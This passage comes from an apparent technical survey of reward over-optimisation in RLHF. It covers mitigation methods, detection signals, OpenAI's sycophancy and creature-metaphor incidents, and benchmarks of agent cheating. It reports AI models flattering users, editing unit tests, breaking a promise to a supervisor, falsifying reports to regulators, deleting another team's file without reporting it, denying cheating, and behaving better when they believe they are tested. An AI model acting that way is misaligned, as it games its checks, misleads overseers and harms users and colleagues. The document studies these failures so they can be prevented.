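These findings are consistent with the earlier gains. Coste and colleagues scored their policies with a gold reward model, and those scores cannot reveal a fault that other reward models learned from the gold model's own labels. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the text itself. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, which may have given it more time to find mistakes that the reward models shared.

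A later theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for the average of n reward models drawn independently from one training process. Independent errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so five models reduce them to about 45% of their original size and 20 models to about 22%. The theorem states that the true reward of the optimal policy under a KL penalty converges at the same rate, but to the result of training on the process's average reward model, which includes any bias its reward models share.

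The theorem also says little about small ensembles under a weak penalty. Its bound multiplies the remaining error by a factor that can be as large as

e^(2m/β) / β,

where m is the largest reward in absolute size. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, that factor can reach almost 5 billion.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

An ensemble can flag unfamiliar responses, but developers need new labels to learn whether those responses are good. They can collect these labels by periodically pausing training, asking people to compare the current policy's responses, and retraining the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.

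Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during each such run. They collected labels faster at the start, so halfway through training they had 75% of the new labels planned for the run. If labellers fell behind schedule, training paused until they caught up.

Collecting comparisons during training made little or no difference on the two style tasks but appeared to help with summaries. On the style tasks, labellers preferred policies trained on 5,000 choices collected during training to policies trained on 5,000 collected beforehand 50% of the time for sentiment and 52% for description. For summaries, with 60,000 choices per policy, they preferred the policy with fresh comparisons 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. Every policy also had a KL penalty, so any gain was in addition to what the penalty provided. The researchers warned that results varied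 considerably between training runs, and that a similar gap in their automatic scores might be mostly noise.

Fresh comparisons cannot correct a mistake that labellers keep making. The summarisers that learned to copy whole sentences were trained with fresh comparisons, and each new batch of labels reinforced the copying.

**An estimate for repeated rounds.** Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate what retraining is worth. Suppose developers divide a total distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers a distance of d/k and gains

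(d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)).

Since ln(d/k) equals ln d − ln k, adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

The extra gain from retraining is therefore b × d × ln k. With the invented coefficients used earlier, a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round peaks at a distance of 4.5 with a gold reward of 1.8. Covering the same distance would give a gold reward of 3.0 in two rounds, 4.3 in four and 5.5 in eight. Doubling the number of rounds adds the same amount each time.

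The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. The first assumption is doubtful if developers split a fixed number of labels between rounds, because reward models trained on fewer comparisons are easier to over-optimise. A policy that has already improved may also have less left to gain.

The estimate must also fail when k is large, because the formula is wrong at very short distances. Gao and colleagues leave finding the shortest usable distance to future research. They also note that retraining does not change the a term, so any loss from ordinary noise in the reward model remains.

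### Bounding the reward

Some safeguards keep the reward model as it is but change how training uses its scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that several versions of PPO began to produce worse answers once the learned reward passed a threshold, which was about 6 in one set-up. Their method, Preference As Reward, makes very high scores worth little more than moderately high ones. It compares each response with a reference response to the same prompt and trains on

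shaped reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)),

where r and r_ref are the learned rewards of the two responses. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the policy's response. Going from a lead of 0 to a lead of 2 raises the shaped reward from 0.50 to 0.88, while going from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02.

Bounding the reward also makes PPO more stable. PPO trains an extra network, called a critic, to predict how much reward a response will receive. Very large rewards make those predictions harder to learn, and bad predictions lead to erratic changes in the policy.

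Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model and had a language model compare its answers with the supervised baseline's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives win rates corrected for length. Minmax rescales each reward using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. WARM averages the weights of several reward models into a single model, which gives some of the benefit of an ensemble without having to score each answer with every model.

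| Method | Win rate after one pass through the prompts | Win rate at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The team chose the best checkpoints on a different test set, which explains how the last method could score slightly lower there. Shaping the reward kept the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less, but it did not produce a better policy than ordinary PPO at its best. During a second pass of training, WARM and minmax deteriorated but Preference As Reward did not. The researchers still expect any method to fail if training continues long enough.

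Raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved ordinary PPO's win rate during training, as did capping the reward. The benchmark results do not include these versions, so they do not show whether shaping is better than a well-chosen β.

Some of the benefit may be specific to PPO. With GRPO, which has no critic and already rescales each reward relative to its group, the team saw no reward hacking, and shaping gave only a slight improvement late in training. The method needs little extra compute, however, since one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, though using none worked much worse.

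In the three-response example from the previous sections, response B is the best, and the reward model badly overrates the rare response C. If A is the reference, shaping changes the learned rewards of A, B and C from 0, 1 and 5 to 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99. C's lead over B was four times B's lead over A, but after shaping the two leads are almost equal. The highest true reward that any β can achieve rises from 0.51 to 0.79. But shaping never changes the order of the responses, so C still has the highest learned reward, and with a β of 0.03 the optimal policy gives C 94% of the time.

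### Avoiding narrow peaks in the reward

If adding an odd tag to an answer makes its learned reward jump, the jump is probably a mistake, since so small an edit rarely makes an answer much better. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy away from narrow peaks like this one. They subtract from the training objective a multiple of the squared length of its gradient:

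expected learned reward − γ × ‖gradient‖².

Near a narrow peak, even a slight shift in the policy's parameters produces a large gradient, so penalizing large gradients steers training towards broader peaks. To apply this penalty, the program calculates the gradient, nudges the parameters in that direction and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the parameters to shrink the gradient.

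The theory links narrow peaks to errors in the reward model. Suppose that two similar responses can differ by at most 0.5 in true reward, but their learned rewards differ by more than 2. The reward model must be wrong about at least one of them. If a share p of the policy's pairs of responses are like this, the reward model's average loss on those responses exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

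2 × [s(2) − s(0.5)]² × p,

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). With p at 10%, the excess is at least 0.013. Other parts of the argument assume that actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do. Text doesn't, so for language models the case rests mainly on experiments.

**Resetting the reference policy.** A related method keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the supervised baseline with the current policy. If training reached the optimum each time, resetting would be the same as weakening the penalty. The first optimum is proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β), and using it as the new reference gives

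π₀ × e^(r/β) × e^(r/β) = π₀ × e^(2r/β),

which is the optimum for a penalty half as strong.

Resets did better than any fixed β that the team tried. On Reddit summaries scored by a gold reward model, resets raised the win rates of three policies by about 8 to 16 percentage points over GRPO with a fixed reference. A fourth policy's win rate fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. Ackermann and colleagues think resets help because, once the reward levels off between resets, the gradient shrinks, the policy settles in a flatter region, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's responses. Each reset therefore has to come well after the reward has stopped rising, so training takes many more steps.

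**Comparison with a KL penalty.** The team then compared the methods on general instructions. A language model both supplied the comparisons and judged the results. The team tuned the strength of each method separately and stopped each run early. The table gives win rates against a set of reference answers.

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
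| No safeguard | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the researchers repeated the whole process twice more, giving them three reward models of different accuracy. The gradient penalty did clearly better than a KL penalty or resets with the weaker reward models, but resets came out slightly ahead with the most accurate one. Three reward models are too few to tell at what accuracy resets overtake the gradient penalty, but the pattern makes sense if the gradient penalty helps mainly by avoiding the reward model's errors.

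The gradient penalty also helped when a small language model judged answers to school maths problems. Without any safeguard, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the judge, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In another maths experiment, the gradient penalty lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by only about 1%.

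The gradient penalty cannot detect a reward error that covers a broad region. A general preference for longer answers might produce such a region, because many similar long answers would all score too highly. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could even encourage reward hacking if the reward has flat but wrong peaks, though they did not see this happen.

### Stopping early with a guarantee

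Developers could also avoid over-optimisation by stopping training in time, if they could calculate when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for developers who can put an upper limit on how much the true and learned rewards differ.

The rule uses the visit counts described earlier. For each reward, one direction of change in these counts raises expected reward fastest. The difference between two rewards is the angle between their directions. An angle of zero means they rank all policies alike.

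Training first moves the policy straight in the direction of the learned reward. If the angle between this direction and the true reward's direction is below 90°, the true reward rises too. But no action can have a probability below zero, so the possible policies occupy a region with flat sides. When the policy reaches a side, it has to turn and continue along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further turn takes the policy's path further from the learned reward's direction, which makes a drop in the true reward more likely.

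Suppose the developers know that the true and learned rewards are at most an angle θ apart, and the next training step is at an angle φ to the learned reward. The step could then be as much as φ + θ away from the true reward. It can lower the true reward only if that sum is more than 90°, which is the same as

cos φ < sin θ.

Developers can measure cos φ, the learned reward gained per unit of movement divided by the most that any direction could give. They should stop optimizing when this ratio falls below sin θ, which is 0.17 for an angle of 10°, 0.5 for 30° and 0.87 for 60°. A less accurate reward model has a larger θ, so it requires an earlier stop.

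Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. Further optimisation eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But because the rule has to allow for every true reward within the angle, it often stops optimisation while the actual true reward is still rising. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when the angle was small.

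These experiments had no supervised baseline, so they do not compare the rule with the usual KL penalty. In one version, the team controlled optimisation with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards choosing actions at random. In that version, the rule in effect set how weak the penalty could safely become.

The guarantee depends entirely on θ. If the true angle is larger than the developers believe, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements, and acknowledge that calculating visit counts takes a lot of computation in large environments.

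The angle is also awkward to use for language models. If each response counts as a single action, the angle weights every possible text equally, and almost all possible texts are gibberish. A reward model's scores for gibberish are arbitrary, so it could rank sensible answers very well and still be close to 90° from the true reward. The rule would then stop training almost immediately.

### Training directly on preferences

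DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit. DPO puts its implied reward, β × ln(π/π₀), straight into the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = ln(1 + e^−gap), where

gap = β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)].

This takes less compute than RLHF because the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation still occurs. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use other functions of the gap as the loss. They ran each method at seven values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries.

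For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once. IPO was more resistant and showed little or no over-optimisation with the largest model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

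Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The team also couldn't have found the best policy from training statistics. Among models of the same size, a policy's win rate had little or no connection with how accurately its implied rewards predicted people's choices.

This happens because very different policies can minimize the DPO loss. Suppose the baseline gives responses A, B and C equally often, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which A wins against B and one in which B wins against A. The loss is lowest when the policy makes A and B equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that gives each 1% of the time and C 98% of the time, even though nobody has judged C. A KL penalty in RLHF would penalize the second policy for moving about 1 nat from the baseline, because it is measured on the policy's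 own responses. The DPO loss is computed only on responses in the data, so it doesn't penalize this shift.

To test whether training goes wrong in this way, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a small network to a single comparison between two sequences. All three methods reduced the probability of both sequences and moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. Real datasets contain many more comparisons, but they also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

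Later results provide no evidence that direct training is safer than RLHF with a KL penalty. In the summarisation tests by Ackermann and colleagues, GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty had a win rate 0.5 to 16 percentage points higher than DPO for all four policies. Resetting DPO's reference policy changed its results by less than two points in either direction. The chi-squared version of DPO from the previous section addresses the weakness more directly.

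### Choosing between safeguards

The safeguards act on different parts of training, so developers can use several at once. The best evidence for combining them comes from tests by Coste and colleagues, in which an ensemble with a weak KL penalty worked better than either did alone. None of the safeguards removes errors that labellers and reward models share, so developers still have to check the policy's responses by other means.

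| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Extra cost | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of reward models | Mistakes that differ between reward models | Four or five times the scoring, and separate pretraining for the best results | Mistakes that all members share |
| Fresh comparisons | Poor predictions for the current policy's responses | Labelling throughout training | Labellers' own biases |
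| Bounded reward | Very high, unreliable scores and an unstable critic | One reference response per prompt | Wrong rankings, given enough optimisation |
| Gradient penalty | Narrow peaks in the learned reward | About 1% more time in one test | Broad regions with wrong scores |
| Reference resets | Narrow peaks, and a baseline that holds the policy back | Many more training steps | Little or no gain for some policies |
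| Stopping rule with a guarantee | Optimisation past the point where the true reward may fall | Visit counts, a limit on the angle, and 10–44% of the reward in small tests | No protection if the limit is wrong |
| Direct preference training | Exploitation of a separate reward model | None; cheaper than RLHF | Probability moving to responses nobody has compared |

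## Detecting over-optimisation in training and after release

Developers cannot observe the true reward during training, so they look for over-optimisation indirectly by measuring the same policy in several ways. After release, they can also learn from users' reactions.

### The split reward-model test

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and scored the responses with both. The two scores were close early in training, but later the second model scored the responses lower than the first did. Larger reward models were more robust.

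A simple model shows what the gap between the scores measures. Suppose each score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: the true reward, an error that both reward models share, and an error of the model's own. Let their variances over baseline responses be 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If optimisation raises the first score by 4 points, the straight-line formula for ordinary noise gives these average gains:

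- second score: 4 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 3
- true reward: 4 × 1/2 = 2.

The first reward model overstates the improvement by 2 points, but the gap between the two scores is only 1 point because the shared error raises both. The gap grows from the start, even while the policy is improving, so a growing gap alone is not enough reason to stop training. A fall in the second score is a stronger sign of over-optimisation, although the true reward may have peaked earlier.

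The two halves of the data usually come from the same labellers, so both reward models will learn any preference those labellers have for flattery or length. Using different labellers for the second model would make the test stricter. Pretraining the two models separately would also make it stricter, for the same reason as with ensembles.

Splitting the comparisons between two reward models also leaves each with less data, which makes both easier to over-optimise. Developers could use the split to estimate when problems begin, then train a final reward model on all the comparisons. They also have to be careful about choosing policies by the second model's score, because taking the highest-scoring of 50 checkpoints is a form of best-of-50 selection and partly favours that model's mistakes.

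### Other signs during a run

**KL divergence.** If baseline scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the earlier square-root bound limits a policy's gain in learned reward to 2 points at a KL divergence of 2 nats from the baseline, and to 4 points at 8 nats. If a policy has gained 5 points at 2 nats, high scores must be far more common in the baseline than a normal distribution would predict, so developers should read the policy's highest-scoring responses. If KL divergence keeps rising after the learned reward has levelled off, the policy is changing in ways that do not increase that reward.

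Developers can check for length effects by comparing the learned reward of responses of similar length from before and after training. If the average reward has risen by 1 point overall but by only 0.2 among responses of the same length, most of the gain is associated with longer responses. Human raters can then judge whether the extra text is useful or padding, which the comparison alone can't show.

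A program can count how often each phrase or format appears in the policy's responses and in the baseline's. A few hundred responses are enough to reveal a large change, such as the sharp rise in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found, but rare phrases need much larger samples.

In a blind rating, people compare responses from the policy and the baseline without knowing which is which. This is the only one of these checks that collects human judgments directly, but it is slow and noisy. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 52% could occur with no improvement. Raters can also prefer a wrong answer that looks right, as the tests by Wen and colleagues showed.

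The invented run below shows how the signals work together.

| Checkpoint | Learned reward | Second reward model | KL, nats | Average tokens | Raters preferring it to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2 | 100 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6 | 110 | 66% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 12 | 170 | 61% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 25 | 180 | 48% |

The learned reward and the KL divergence rise throughout, so neither shows where to stop. The second reward model scores checkpoint 3 highest, while raters prefer checkpoint 2. With 400 ratings per checkpoint, the raters' 5-point difference is about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance. But responses became much longer between checkpoints 2 and 3, which suggests that both reward models may give longer responses higher scores. A sensible next step is to have raters compare checkpoints 2 and 3 directly, using responses of similar length.

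Each signal misses some problems that another can catch. The second reward model misses errors it shares with the first, KL divergence measures how much the model has changed but not whether it has improved, and counts of words or phrases detect only the ones chosen in advance. Human ratings cover few responses and depend on what raters notice. Two updates to OpenAI's models show how a fault can go undetected because of these gaps.

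### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

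An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 2 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings carry 25% of the weight, the frank reply leads by

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25.

If their weight rises to 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher. The primary signal penalises flattery as much as before, but training now makes flattery more common.

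Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

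The A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI says it examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. The testers had not shaped the reward, so their impressions deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

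OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday could see the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply, not whether the advice later turned out well. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and take hands-on testing more seriously.

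Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals, explains how user ratings became a reward, or mentions a KL penalty. Nor does either report an experiment in which OpenAI removed only the new signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs ratings probably contributed, but they have not been shown to be the only cause.

A KL penalty might have done little to prevent the problem. For example, if the baseline was too agreeable in 20% of its replies, a policy that was always too agreeable could have a KL divergence from the baseline of only ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

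### The creature metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards

The GPT-4o problem became obvious within days, but another fault took OpenAI months to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked to include creature words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

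A habit like this barely affects the usual training measurements. Suppose that one response in 1,000 originally mentioned a goblin and that the share rose by 175%, to 2.75 in 1,000. The smallest KL divergence that could produce this change is

0.00275 × ln 2.75 + 0.99725 × ln(0.99725/0.999) ≈ 0.001 nats.

Word counts would also need a large sample. In 10,000 responses, the expected number that mention a goblin would rise from 10 to between 27 and 28. That change is noticeable if someone has already decided to check the word. But a program that compared 10,000 words at once would find about 20 increases as statistically unusual by chance alone, so the researcher's suspicion made the count much more informative.

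**Finding the cause.** References to creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one part of ChatGPT. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language and enthusiasm for knowledge. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is roughly

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

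times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses from reinforcement learning. Codex compared the rewards of responses to the same task that did and did not contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

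Comparing responses to the same task helps rule out the possibility that some subjects lead to both mentions of creatures and high scores. It does not fully separate the effect of the word from that of the surrounding style, because a response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Removing the creature from each response and rescoring the response would test the effect of the word alone.

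OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but over training, creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without them. The model uses the same parameters in both cases, so a change trained in one can carry over to the other.

The habit also spread through reused training data. OpenAI used some responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a model could learn the habit by imitation and then produce more examples of it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as unusual numbers of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

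This second route also weakens a KL penalty, because the habit becomes part of the supervised baseline, as cheating did in *Countdown-Code*.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, which fits the explanation that the habit had spread beyond that personality. As a temporary measure, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant.

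OpenAI's account does not mention KL settings, the weight of the Nerdy reward, or how much higher responses mentioning creatures scored. OpenAI also does not explain whether the reward came from human comparisons or from a model judging responses against a description of the personality. The case shows a reward for a style teaching an unintended habit, but it may not be RLHF in the strict sense.

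### Models that reason about their grader

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards, whether the grader is a reward model, a verifier, another language model or anything else that scores its output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well if it expects good behaviour to score highly.

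Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developers' intentions give the same responses as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Their responses differ only when the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

The researchers created such conflicts by fine-tuning models on invented documents, including news articles, memos and textbooks, to change what the models believed. They did not simply state the grader's preference in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what different parties prefer but never how an AI model behaves, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

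The first experiments used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model learned from documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second.

If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The test needs documents that describe two parties with conflicting preferences. When the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it, so the results did not show which party a model was trying to please.

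The team applied this test to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some more realistic ones.

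A second experiment involved a more important choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap, percentage points |
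|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

At the late checkpoint, the 87% rate was close to the rate before any fine-tuning on documents, so the documents did not make a previously honest model dishonest. Fine-tuning on them showed that, late in training, the model mostly kept its word when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

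To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 without that training, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so training on one kind of cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in general.

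In another, less successful check, a model trained specifically to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had also favoured the grader, and the training reduced that tendency. The o3 results come from a single training run, and fine-tuning on documents may change a model in unintended ways.

The study is about automated graders for coding tasks rather than rewards learned from people. Its definition would cover a reward model, but none of the experiments tested whether RLHF makes a model more sensitive to labellers' preferences.

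Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal some reward-seeking. On tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit it, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading.

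### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, Cawley reported in the TechRadar story *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The results come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. The Taiwanese report *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (2026) attributes the warning in Cawley's title to Gray Swan.

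Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

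| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the best and worst models are too large to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Most of the table compares developers with one another, so it is only limited evidence that models have improved over time. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

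Reward-hacking rates from different tests are not comparable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an earlier test of tool-using agents, found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute. Most would not admit it when asked, so asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out.

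The measured rate of cheating also depends on how well testers recognise it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases of cheating on programming tasks, while extra hidden unit tests added little. Long records of an agent's work are harder to check. In *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, 杨 (2026) describes a test by Meta with 169 records of AI agents doing research. The records averaged 264 commands each, and typically only one was a cheat. Claude Opus 5 was the best model at locating the cheats, with an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged commands that really are cheats with the share of cheats that the model flags. If the two shares were equal, each would be about 65%, and the model would miss about a third of the cheats.

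Testing agents one at a time may also understate reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

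All of these measurements concern agents that face verifiers, rules or other automated checks, so they do not estimate how often a model exploits a reward learned from human comparisons. Such exploitation can be harder to detect, because a chatbot that flatters its users may break no rule, whereas an agent that edits a unit test leaves a record that someone can check.

### Whether the two findings conflict

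The low cheating rates and the rise in reward-seeking can both be true. The o3 study examined checkpoints without safety training, while Gray Swan tested newer models in their released form. Gray Swan also counted how often a model cheats, whereas Højmark and colleagues measured how much its behaviour changes with what it believes the grader rewards.

A model could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. At the late o3 checkpoint, the promise-breaking rate was 9% with one set of documents and 87% with the other. A tester who saw only the 9% figure might have thought the model fairly honest. Similarly, training that penalises cheating could produce a model that avoids cheating on principle or one that avoids it because graders now object. A low cheating rate doesn't show which of the two it has produced.

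Early evidence suggests that at least one new model takes shortcuts less often when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

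peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. The newer model also cheated less than its predecessor without the added line, so the improvement isn't only a response to being told about a test. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score on a public benchmark may be lower than its cheating rate in ordinary use. Repeating the o3 experiment on the newest released models would show more directly whether their good behaviour depends on what they believe a grader rewards.
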